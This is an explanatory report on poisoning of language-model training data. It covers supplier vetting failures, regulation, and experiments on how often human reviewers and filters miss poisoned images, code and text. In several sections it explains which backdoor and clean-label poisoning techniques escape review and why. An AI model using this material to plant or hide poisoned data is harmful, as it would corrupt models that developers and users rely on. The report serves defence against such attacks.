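Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was supposed to employ authorities in the relevant fields to help train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism, which relays internal documents obtained by the business magazine Inc., contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with gibberish, incorrect information and text written by GPT models, and in many cases still got paid. The sociologist Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, describes leaked documents as showing that Scale hired en masse for its "expert" programmes without proper vetting.

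None of this is evidence of data poisoning. The contributors seem to have wanted money for little effort, and their bad work had no common purpose. The difference matters because large models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training data, but a tiny amount of deliberately designed error can change their behaviour. The bad work may also never have reached a model, since Google may have discarded it after the contributors were paid.

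The case is still a bad sign for vetting. If writers could be paid for gibberish, a fluent answer with one deliberate flaw would have had a better chance of being accepted. The use of chatbots also makes the dataset's records false, because they list a model's text as the work of a human expert. A developer who tried to guard against hidden traits by recording which model wrote each example would have the wrong source for these examples. A digital signature would not help, because it does not show who or what composed the text.

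Scale AI also kept project material in public Google Docs, according to a Business Insider investigation summarised in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and contractors said that anyone with the link could edit some of the documents. An outsider who could change such a list might restore a banned contributor or discredit an honest one. The reported harm was the exposure of confidential information, not sabotage.

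Forbes reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, dismissed the lead manager on its Anthropic account for embezzlement. Former employees said that he had signed up his father and brother as "experts" and paid them bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stealing through bonuses does not require writing bad training examples, so the case is weak evidence about the quality of the data. It does suggest that someone in a senior position could bring in people of his own choosing, and a saboteur in the same job could have done so to poison the data.

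Mercor also suffered a break-in after attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the exposed material appeared to include identity documents and recordings of users' faces and voices. Mercor (2026) later wrote that the breach affected sensitive information for "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use.

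Stealing identity records doesn't alter training data, but it could make poisoning easier later. A company that verifies its experts by passport and video call relies on the same material the thief would hold. Few companies with millions of registered experts could compensate by getting to know each one personally.

These cases became public because workers complained, documents leaked or money went missing. A competent saboteur would try to leave none of those traces, so the lack of a known poisoning case among contractors is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

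### Official guidance and law

The fullest official advice on protecting training data is the NSA guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI co-wrote. As well as hashes, signatures and ledgers, it recommends encryption, access controls and regular risk assessments. It also recommends that curators certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it, and that buyers consider demanding a formal certificate that it contains no "known compromised data".

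The word "known" weakens such a certificate, since a supplier could sign it honestly after a weak review. The agencies call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it relies on. The report recommends combining careful sourcing with tests of the finished model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring in use. It also describes completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, which strengthens the case for protecting the data before training.

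NIST finalised voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI systems in March 2025. They are mainly meant to give developers, evaluators and regulators a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its relevant articles cover only "high-risk" systems. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, or in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers of these systems to manage how they source, label and clean their data. The datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", which leaves room for argument about how much review is enough.

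According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article's general requirement is resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits a hacker better than a contractor the provider has paid to write examples. However, the poisoning clause does not specify who the attacker must be, so regulators could reasonably apply it to insiders too.

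Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were delayed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

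## What expert reviewers catch when they read training examples

Hashes and signatures preserve whatever the reviewers approved, including anything they should have rejected. The value of vetting therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' miss rate. In mostly small experiments, that rate has ranged from zero to about 96%, depending on what the attacker changed.

### Wrong labels and altered images

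In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) report the most complete test of professional reviewers. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They poisoned 100 images in each dataset, using a different published attack for each dataset. Forty-eight workers from three data-labelling companies then reviewed one dataset each, with three workers per dataset. The workers saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and the label correct.

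| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Poisoned share of the images left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

The workers also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that false alarms were equally common in every dataset and that the curator deletes any image a single worker flags. Every dataset began with 10% of its images poisoned. Review would remove most of the poisoned images where the label was wrong, but hardly any where the attacker had altered only the image.

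Workers missed just over 86% of the altered images that kept their correct labels, an attack known as clean-label poisoning. That is close to guessing, since a worker who flagged a tenth of the pictures at random would miss 90% of the poison. Workers missed slightly more of the pictures when both the image and the label had been changed than when only the label was wrong. They were probably reacting to the label and overlooking the change to the image.

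The study used only one dataset, and its pictures are so small that clean ones can look damaged. The result for label-only poison comes from one attack and three workers, who between them missed about 25 of 300 poisoned pictures. The workers were professional labellers, not subject experts. That hardly matters for telling a cat from a ship, but a radiologist checking diagnoses might do much better or worse than these rates suggest. Expert knowledge would probably add little where the label is right and the picture looks unchanged.

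Participants noticed more in a larger study, *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which collected 30,369 judgements from advanced computer science students across 20 attacks and six image datasets. Half of the attacks alter the images given to a finished model rather than its training data, so the study's averages describe how well people notice altered images in general.

| What the student could compare the image with | Altered images noticed | Clean images wrongly flagged |
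|---|---|---|
| The original of the same image | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Three clean images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% |

Students with nothing to compare flagged more altered images than students with three reference images, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean ones. The gap between the share of altered images flagged and the share of clean images flagged roughly measures how well people tell the two apart. It was 71 percentage points when students could see the original image, 50 when they had reference images and 44 when they had nothing to compare. Experts who vet new data will rarely have the originals, because a developer who already had trustworthy originals would train on those.

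Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. With reference images, students noticed 89% of the pictures with a small pasted patch, but only 17.8% of those that had been slightly warped. They noticed a colour filter in 98.6% of cases when they could compare the picture with the original, but in only 33% to 39% when they could not. Many of these attacks leave marks that anyone can see, which probably explains much of the difference from the image-only result of Zeng and colleagues. The students also worked quickly, taking a median of 66 seconds over 20 images when they had references, so careful professionals might do better.

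Reviewers seem to raise fewer false alarms when pictures are larger. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much bigger than CIFAR-10's, students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean images in all three set-ups. On one set of digits over coloured backgrounds, they wrongly flagged 48.8% of clean images when they had no reference. The tiny pictures in the *META-SIFT* study may therefore have inflated its false alarm rate, but they do not necessarily explain its misses, because students found faint noise harder to notice in ImageNet's more complex photographs.

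Liu and colleagues had first planned to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 200 questionnaires from workers with approval ratings above 95%. The answers were almost completely random, with workers calling about half of the pairs different whether they were identical or totally different. A developer who bought review of this quality would have no protection, despite having records of a human check. The researchers discovered the problem only because they had included pairs with obvious answers, which any curator could do.

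Newer attacks can be invisible even to people who know what to look for. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told 20 participants what triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick the poisoned image from each group of five. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. Results were almost the same for CIFAR-10 and two datasets of larger images, so low resolution was not the cause. The test made detection easier by showing clean images beside each poisoned one and poisoning one image in five. However, the poisoned images came from an image generator, and the researchers suggest that flaws in generated images make triggers harder to spot.

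Xiang and colleagues were testing their own attack, and the same is true of most of the experiments on code and text. Inventors of an attack have a reason to choose a test that makes it look undetectable. Zeng and colleagues had a different motive, since they were proposing software to do what human reviewers could not. Liu and colleagues had neither motive, and their results are the most favourable to human review.

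### Code

Software engineers can follow what code does, so they have more information to judge an example by than a labeller looking at a small picture. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked three engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, to find the poisoned examples in three sets of 375 code samples. About 5% of each set was poisoned. The engineers knew what data poisoning was, but not what form it would take.

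The expert reviewers found every poisoned sample in the set where the attacker had added the same lines of code each time, and 88.89% in the set where the added lines varied. They found only 4.45% in the set where the changes were small and differed from one sample to the next. They spent an average of 126 minutes on this last set, compared with 44 minutes on the easiest.

Interviews with the engineers help explain these results. One engineer noticed an error-handling statement that had already appeared three times and used the code editor's search function to find the other copies. Searching did not work when the added lines varied, so another engineer had to reread the code. In the hardest set, the engineer who had spotted the repeated statement found no common pattern and flagged messy code instead. On average, 97% of what the three engineers flagged in that set was clean. The paper calls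 this figure a false positive rate, but it makes sense only as the share of flagged samples that were clean, because one engineer scored 100% and surely did not flag every clean sample.

Three people are too few to give precise rates, but the difference between 100% and 4.45% is too large to be an accident. The interviews showed that the engineers did best when they could compare samples and search the whole set, so a review system that presents each example alone would prevent experts from using their most effective method. Large projects that divide a dataset among many reviewers have the same problem, because each person may see only one copy of a repeated oddity.

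### Text

Readers of ordinary text also catch clumsy poison more often than fluent poison. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students picked the sample they thought contained a backdoor from each set of five, judging by how natural each one sounded. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. On one task, the students were right 97.1% of the time when the trigger was an awkward sentence, but only 44.1% after the researchers smoothed the wording. When the trigger was a topic instead of a particular sentence, they did worse than chance.

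Research experience does not seem to make reviewers reliable at spotting poisoned text. For *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents of the kind that an AI system looks up to answer a question. These are not training data, but a reviewer would face much the same difficulty with either. The annotators flagged 83.3% of the documents planted by one older attack, 56.7% of those from another, and 14.7% of those from the paper's new attack. They also flagged 7.3% of the clean documents, and the difference between 14.7% and 7.3% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). The annotators judged whether a passage sounded factual without checking whether it was true, so a reviewer who looked up the claims might have caught more.

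Knowledge of the subject matters more when the poison is a false statement. Three annotators for *DeepStress* (2026) read 50 generated documents, some with deliberate factual errors. Their judgements of accuracy matched the intended ones 85.5% of the time. That figure includes accurate documents they correctly accepted, so it does not measure the share of errors they caught. Some errors were easy to recognise for a reader who knew the topic, while others were plausible to non-specialists. This is a good argument for using experts against attacks like the medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues simulated, where each article contains something a doctor could recognise as wrong.

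Experience with a particular kind of text can help too. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), frequent users recognise AI-written text more accurately than most detection software. A curator could employ them to catch contractors who submit a chatbot's work as their own, as contributors to Scale AI's expert programme reportedly did. Frequent users can do this because AI-written text has visible patterns that a reader can learn, so experience of this kind would not help reviewers find poisoned examples that have no visible signs.

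Of these experiments, a pilot in *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) comes closest to ordinary vetting of text. Six doctoral students in machine learning looked for poison among 100 short sentences, one of which was poisoned. The students had unlimited time and had read the paper about the attack, but did not know how many sentences were poisoned, if any. Two of the six found the poisoned sentence.

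The researchers draw no conclusion from this pilot, because it was so small and because one poisoned sentence in 100 is far more than a real dataset would contain. Unlike normal reviewers, the students also could not see the labels. The attack starts from sentences whose labels contradict their meaning, such as a complaint labelled "positive". A reviewer who saw both the sentence and its label might have rejected it as a labelling mistake, as the workers in the *META-SIFT* study did with most of the wrongly labelled pictures.

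### Why reviewers catch some poison and miss the rest

Reviewers in all these experiments could judge whether an example was true and whether it looked like it belonged in the dataset. People therefore catch most false examples, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", and most that look out of place, such as a clumsy sentence. But an example is poisonous because of its effect on a model during training, and a person cannot see that effect by reading the example.

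More care or knowledge may not help reviewers catch clean-label poison, because a reviewer who passes it has correctly judged its truth and fit. Software that judges examples in the same way has the same problem. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned prompts and answers that resemble ordinary training pairs on the subject. The researchers tested three programs that look for unusual text and an AI judge that rates the quality of each example, and most versions of these checks found no poisoned examples.

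Backdoors complicate review further because the harmful pattern may be visible only across a group of examples, as with the rhyming answers to "marigold" questions. The engineers who searched for repeated code were looking for this kind of pattern, but they failed when the attacker left no repeated code to find.

Expert vetting is therefore most useful in fields such as medicine or law, where a false statement can do harm without any trigger. But an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor and knows that experts will read the data would do best to make every example accurate and natural, and several of these experiments suggest that this works.

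### Mistakes nobody was hiding

Human checking also misses simple mistakes that nobody has tried to disguise, even in heavily used datasets. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong labels on 3.3% of the images across ten datasets, and on 6% of those in the part of ImageNet that researchers use to test models.

Exams written by specialists can also contain errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models on four statistics exams. When at most one model agreed with the official answer to a multiple-choice question, a person checked that question against the exam materials. These checks found two wrong answers in the official key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions (8%), and none among the 48 multiple-choice questions in two other exams. The true number may be higher, because the method could miss a wrong answer that two or more models agreed with.

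Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that academics wrote to test AI models, still needed repairs after experts reviewed it before release. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a second round in which specialists from two independent suppliers rechecked the questions and answers, with further staff to settle difficult cases. They revised faulty items and audited the repaired versions again. When several strong AI models all failed a question, the team could send it back to the experts in case the question was ambiguous or its official answer was wrong.

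These error rates measure how many labels are wrong after review, not what share of the errors reviewers missed. Calculating that share requires knowing how many labels were wrong before review. If 6% are wrong afterwards, reviewers might have missed half of an initial 12% or a tenth of an initial 60%. Given these rates, a single round of expert review is still unlikely to leave a dataset free of false statements, even when no one is trying to insert any.

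The checks that found these mistakes would also do little against clean-label poisoning. Disagreement between AI models and an official answer can warn that the answer is wrong, but clean-label poisoned examples have correct answers, so this warning would not appear.

*HLE-Verified* also sets out the principle that including a flawed question distorts the results, while excluding a sound one mainly reduces coverage. A curator worried about poisoning might conclude that deleting every doubtful training example is safer. But losing coverage is more serious for training data than for an exam, because a model learns from what remains.

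### When a second reviewer helps

Having two people read every example can reduce misses, but their miss rates multiply only if they err independently. A single worker in the *META-SIFT* study missed 8.33% of label-only poison, so two independent reviewers would miss 0.7%. In practice, both reviewers will tend to miss the same hard-to-spot examples.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a typical reviewer misses poisoned example i with probability mᵢ, and that the two reviewers do not consult each other. The share that both miss is the average of mᵢ × mᵢ over all the poisoned examples, which equals

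share missed by both = m² + variance of mᵢ

where m is the average miss rate. The simple product m × m is right only if the variance is zero, meaning that every poisoned example is equally hard to spot.

If half the altered images in a poisoned dataset have wrong labels and half have correct labels (clean-label poison), and a reviewer misses 10.8% of the first kind and 86% of the second, the average miss rate is 48.4%. Squaring that average predicts that two reviewers would both miss 23% of the poisoned images. The true figure is 38%, nearly all of it clean-label poison. With ten reviewers, the same method predicts that almost nothing would get through, but 11% still would.

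Even that 11% figure overstates the benefit of extra reviewers, because it leaves out the clean images they wrongly flag. If each of the ten wrongly flags 9.13% of clean images and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 62% of the clean images. They would catch much of the clean-label poison only because they were discarding most of the dataset. Two reviewers would wrongly flag 17%, which may be acceptable if the second greatly reduces misses.

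There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers miss the same examples. Zeng and colleagues report averages and the spread between workers, but not whether the three workers on a dataset missed the same pictures. The annotators in *SilentRetrieval* agreed closely, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of this agreement must come from documents that were obviously good or bad, but it still suggests that a document that fooled one annotator often fooled the others. The 14.7% catch rate in that study already combines the ratings of several people.

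A second reviewer is more likely to help if they look for different problems than the first. A doctor could check the facts in a set of medical answers while a security specialist searched the whole set for repeated phrases and odd associations. Two doctors with the same training, reading the same answers one at a time, would probably miss mostly the same problems. Hiring reviewers through separate suppliers, as in *HLE-Verified*, also makes it harder for a dishonest contractor to approve its own poisoned examples.

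### When poison is rare

Poison was far more common in all these experiments than it would be in practice. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the images in the *META-SIFT* study, about 5% of the code samples, and three-quarters of the documents in *SilentRetrieval*. Xue and colleagues propose a more realistic test, in which annotators would search a full training set of over 67,000 sentences. Their main experiments on that dataset used 50 poisoned sentences, or about one in 1,350.

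Reviewers are likely to look less carefully when poisoned examples are rare, as people tend to do when they search for something they almost never find. This is a familiar concern in airport baggage screening. Two of the three engineers in the code study thought that the hardest triggers would be very difficult to find at a lower poisoning rate. Rarity may also change what reviewers count as suspicious. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, cites a finding by Levari and colleagues that a category's share of a sample can shift how readily annotators apply it. Reviewers who see almost no poison might therefore begin to flag harmless oddities.

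Only one of the experiments varied how rare the poison was. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find altered texts in a pool of 200. As in *SilentRetrieval*, these were documents for an AI system to look up, not training data. The readers' F1 score combines the share of altered texts they found with the share of their flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. It was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were altered and 0.09 when two were.

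This drop could have happened without any loss of vigilance. When altered texts become rarer, an equally skilled reader makes fewer correct flags but still raises false alarms, so F1 falls. A reader who always caught 81% of altered texts and flagged 17% of clean ones would also score 0.49 with 20 altered texts and 0.09 with two. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that rarity made the readers less careful, and better evidence that false alarms far outnumber correct flags when poison is rare.

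False alarms become a serious problem at the scale of a training set, even if reviewers never tire. Suppose 100 of a million examples have altered content and wrong labels, and reviewers perform as they did in the *META-SIFT* study. They would catch about 89 of the 100 but also flag about 91,000 clean examples, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. In the study, where poison was common, about half of the flags on datasets with this kind of poison would have been correct. The curator could delete every flagged example and lose 9% of the clean data, or pay someone to reread about 91,000 examples to find the 89 poisoned ones.

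## How much data experts can review, and what a sample can show

Reviewers can only catch poison in the examples they read, and the largest training sets contain far more text than any group of experts could read.

### What one reading costs

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A later experiment, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, measured 252 words a minute. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so these speeds are roughly 19,000 and 20,200 tokens an hour. At 20,000 tokens an hour, reading a trillion tokens once would take 50 million hours, or about 28,000 person-years if each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. At $50 an hour, this would cost $2.5 billion.

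The median of 3,262 hourly rates advertised on AITraining.jobs, a job board for people who train AI, was also $50 on 5 December 2026 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). That median includes transcription and basic labelling, so expert time probably costs more. Mercor gives an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. In January, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reported $86. Some specialists cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for physicists. Rates for the same field also differ between suppliers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, lists median rates for medicine and nursing from $37 on one platform to $180 on another.

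A developer would also pay the supplier's margin on top of these rates. University projects pay much less. Two reviewers with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour checking data for *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal chatbots. Experienced data scientists earned $24 an hour on *ORCA* (2026), a test of how well AI translates code. Reading a trillion tokens would cost $750 million at $15 an hour and $20 billion at $400 an hour.

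The table estimates how long it would take to read several datasets once, assuming one minute for each fine-tuning example and one hour for every 20,000 tokens of other text.

| Material | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 short fine-tuning examples | 867 | $43,000 | $78,000 |
| Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs | 37,500 | $1.9 million | $3.4 million |
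| English Wikipedia in Olmo 3's corpus (2.7 billion tokens) | 135,000 | $6.8 million | $12 million |
| Olmo 3's midtraining data (100 billion tokens) | 5 million | $250 million | $450 million |
| One trillion tokens | 50 million | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Olmo 3's pretraining data (5.9 trillion tokens) | 295 million | $15 billion | $27 billion |

Finding enough experts may be harder than paying for them. Mercor pays its experts more than $4 million a day, which buys about 44,000 hours of work at its average rate. If all those hours went to reading, a trillion tokens would take about three years, and Olmo 3's pretraining data about 18. Crowdworkers are easier to hire. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three of them labelled each example for a total of £0.41. But Liu and colleagues got random answers from Mechanical Turk, which shows that such a check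 can have little value.

Having experts read a web-scale corpus would also cost far more than training the model. Kandpal and Raffel's *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch, at 30 words a minute, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even at $3.85 an hour. People read about eight times faster than that writing speed, but an expert's $50 an hour is 13 times the writers' wage, so a single expert reading would cost about 1.6 times as much as the writing. The models date from 2016 to 2024, and the ratio of writing cost to training cost may be different for newer ones.

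### Fine-tuning sets are small enough to read

By contrast, one person could check 52,000 short examples in about half a working year at a minute each, though that pace is realistic only for simple ones. Each legal reviewer for *LexPilot* spent 15 hours on 800 short consultations, or about 68 seconds per consultation, but only had to decide whether each one gave enough information. Experts on *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, had an estimated 2.5 hours to revise or evaluate 80 items, or just under two minutes per item.

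Harder material takes longer to review. Validators for *MRMR* (2025), a set of expert-level questions with images, needed four minutes per question. Experts on *ORCA* needed 15 minutes to verify a translated task and an hour for a whole project. Reviewing the 52,000 examples at 15 minutes each would take 13,000 hours and cost about $1.2 million at $90 an hour.

The estimate for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data is probably too low for the same reason. Training after the long-text stage used 45 billion tokens, which would take 2.25 million hours to read. That total probably includes repeated text and text the model generated during training, so the true reading time should lie between the earlier estimate and 2.25 million hours.

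A quick check adds little to the cost of examples that developers commission from experts. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume that each expert-made example costs about $100. At that price, a one-minute check at $90 an hour adds 1.5%. They also estimate that spending on human-labelled data in 2024 was 3.1 times the computing cost of training the leading models. That comparison is rough, because it sets the revenue of whole companies against the cost of the final training runs of six models.

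Synthetic data reverses this relationship. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), language models wrote and labelled pairs of answers for one to two cents per pair. A minute of expert review at $50 an hour costs 83 cents, at least 40 times as much. Language models now write much of the data for the later stages of training, so review could easily become the most expensive part of producing a fine-tuning set.

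### What a random sample can show

If a dataset is too large to read in full, a developer can read a random sample. Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests some items from a batch and rejects the whole batch if too many are faulty.

If a share r of the examples is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n examples contains no poison is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r this is close to e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The result is known as the rule of three:

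examples to read for a 95% chance of meeting poison ≈ 3/r

If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, a reviewer has to read 12,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which takes 200 hours at a minute each. Most developers could afford that, but a reviewer can read a poisoned document without recognising it. If a share r of the documents is poisoned and reviewers recognise a share d of those they read, the sample has to grow from 3/r to 3/(r × d). Workers in the *META-SIFT* study flagged roughly 14% of clean-label poisoned images, and at that rate the sample would have to be about 86,000 documents.

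That sample would contain about 21 poisoned documents, of which the reviewers would flag three. At the same study's false alarm rate of 9.13%, they would also flag about 7,800 clean documents, so they might well conclude that all their flags were false alarms.

If the same 250 poisoned documents are in a dataset of a billion, they are a thousand times rarer. The sample grows to 12 million documents, or 86 million if reviewers recognise only 14% of the poisoned documents they read. At a minute per document, the smaller sample takes 200,000 hours and costs $10 million at $50 an hour. To be reasonably sure of seeing at least one of k poisoned documents, a reviewer has to read about 3/k of the dataset, whatever its size, which is 1.2% for 250 documents. Since 250 documents were enough at every model size in the UK AISI experiments, a larger dataset makes inspection more expensive without necessarily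 making the attack harder.

By the same rule, reviewers who read n random examples and find nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the true rate of faults is below 3/n, provided they would have recognised any fault. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity test for AI, reviewers who could not see the existing labels rechecked 90 of 1,400 tasks and found two wrong labels. For one group of tasks, the audit used the rule of three to put the upper limit on errors at 7.5%, which corresponds to a sample of 40 with no errors.

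A limit like that may be good enough for a benchmark, but it would allow 75,000 poisoned documents in a training set of a million. Even if a sample of 12,000 from a billion documents is clean, up to 250,000 of the billion could still be poisoned. Sampling can rule out widespread contamination, but it is a poor way to rule out an attack that uses a few hundred documents.

Developers can also go wrong by reading only what a filter has flagged. This can find bad examples, but it gives no estimate of how many the filter missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves this for procedures that pick out relevant items from a large collection. Two datasets could differ only in the documents that nobody reads, which are all clean in one dataset and partly poisoned in the other. Reviewers would see the same documents either way, so they couldn't tell which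 dataset they had. To estimate the filter's miss rate, they have to sample the documents it passed.

### What false alarms cost

If 250 of a million documents were deliberately mislabelled, reviewers with the *META-SIFT* workers' error rates would flag about 229 of them and about 91,000 clean documents. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 9.13% to about 0.02%.

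A developer could have a second group of reviewers reread the flagged documents instead of deleting them all. This would take about 1,500 hours, compared with 16,700 for the first reading. If the second group had the same error rates and erred independently, rereading would restore about 83,000 clean documents and 19 poisoned ones, leaving 40 poisoned documents in the dataset instead of 21. The second reading is therefore worthwhile if the developer would accept one more poisoned document for every 4,400 or so clean ones kept.

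Clean-label poison makes the exchange much worse, because deleting everything the reviewers flagged would remove only about 35 of 250 poisoned examples.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how the check works. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested software audits on 50,000 images, 1,500 of which had deliberately wrong labels. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, an established method discarded 8,555 clean images, while their preferred audit discarded 69. A person could recheck the 1,419 images that this audit removed in about 24 hours.

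That was the easiest case tested. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, which look alike, the same audit discarded 2,082 clean images to catch 90% of the wrong labels. It caught only 1.4% of the wrong labels when the attacker knew how the audit worked and chose which labels to change accordingly.

Dey and Islam also found that a better detection score did not guarantee a safer model. On the dog and cat images, a rival method scored slightly higher than their audit on a common measure of detection, but attacks on the resulting model succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% with their audit. A developer comparing ways to check data should therefore train a model on the data each method keeps and test how well it resists attacks.

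### Where to spend a limited budget

A sensible plan is to review first wherever an hour of work prevents the most harm. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards. A cheap automatic check sometimes rewards answers that only appear to solve the problem, and the developer can afford a limited number of better checks. Under the paper's assumptions, the best plan ranks groups of answers by the benefit per check and works down the list until the budget runs out. A similar rule for training data might be

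value of an hour of review = examples read per hour × chance that each is poisoned × chance that the reviewer recognises the poison × harm if it stays

Rough values are enough to set some priorities, though nobody can measure all of these precisely. Fine-tuning data ranks high because it is small and has a strong effect on behaviour. Subjects such as medicine, where expert review works best, also rank high. The formula also shows when slow, careful reading is worth the time. A reviewer who recognises 14% of poisoned examples at one minute each would have to recognise more than 56% to justify spending four minutes on each.

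New or unusual sources deserve extra review only if they are more likely to be poisoned. Suppose 200 contractors each write 5,000 examples, and one of them poisons 250. That is 5% of the contractor's work, so a random sample of 60 of their examples has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. Reviewing 60 from every contractor takes 12,000 readings, and a random sample of the whole dataset would need to be about as large to give the same chance. If the developer has good reason to think the poisoner is one of ten new contractors, 600 readings are enough.

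Some evidence suggests that targeted checking saves work. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) deals with labels that feed into a later calculation, such as wildlife records that determine payments for protecting biodiversity. The researchers had experts check the labels that most affected the result, and typically reached the precision they wanted with fewer checks than competing methods. The method saves less work when the data is uniform, and it assumes the experts are right. It also deals with mistakes in general, whereas a poisoner can choose where to put the errors.

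An attacker who learns that reviewers concentrate on new contractors and medical text can use an established account and write about something else. Reserving some reviews for random checks on every source would make this riskier for the attacker, especially in fine-tuning data, where a modest sample covers a useful share of the dataset. In a web-scale corpus, the same number of checks would almost certainly miss a few hundred poisoned documents, so software has to do most of the checking.

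## What automated filters remove when no person can read everything

Most software that developers use to filter web text was not built to stop attackers, so any poison it removes is a side effect. Filters designed to detect poisoning are newer, and the main tests of them have used fine-tuning data.

### From web page to training text

Developers receive a web page as code that mixes the main text with menus, buttons and scripts. An extraction program tries to keep only the main text. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual collection, started from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, skipped sites on a blocklist of adult content, and extracted the text of the rest.

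Simple rules then remove pages that don't look like prose. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean language model, lists rules against pages where many lines end in an ellipsis or begin with a bullet point, because such lines tend to be incomplete sentences or parts of navigation lists. Other common rules concern a page's length, proportion of symbols and amount of repetition.

A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in the language the developer wants. The filter used for *FineWeb2* counts a page as English if its estimate is 0.65 or more, and about 40% of the extracted pages passed.

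The quality filter runs next. Developers typically train it to recognise approved kinds of writing, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages, so a page's score measures how closely it resembles them. Pages in unusual dialects or on unusual subjects can therefore score lower.

Software also removes duplicates, sometimes before the quality filter runs. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash, while near-copies need an approximate comparison.

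Together these steps discard most web pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. The rules and the language filter left 38.7 billion, and removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, 5% of the original number. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, shrank from 5.39 billion raw records to 148 million, or 2.7%, before any quality filtering. The rules seem to discard few pages that a quality filter would have scored highly. When the Portuguese team exempted high-scoring pages from the rules, it kept only 0.4% more documents.

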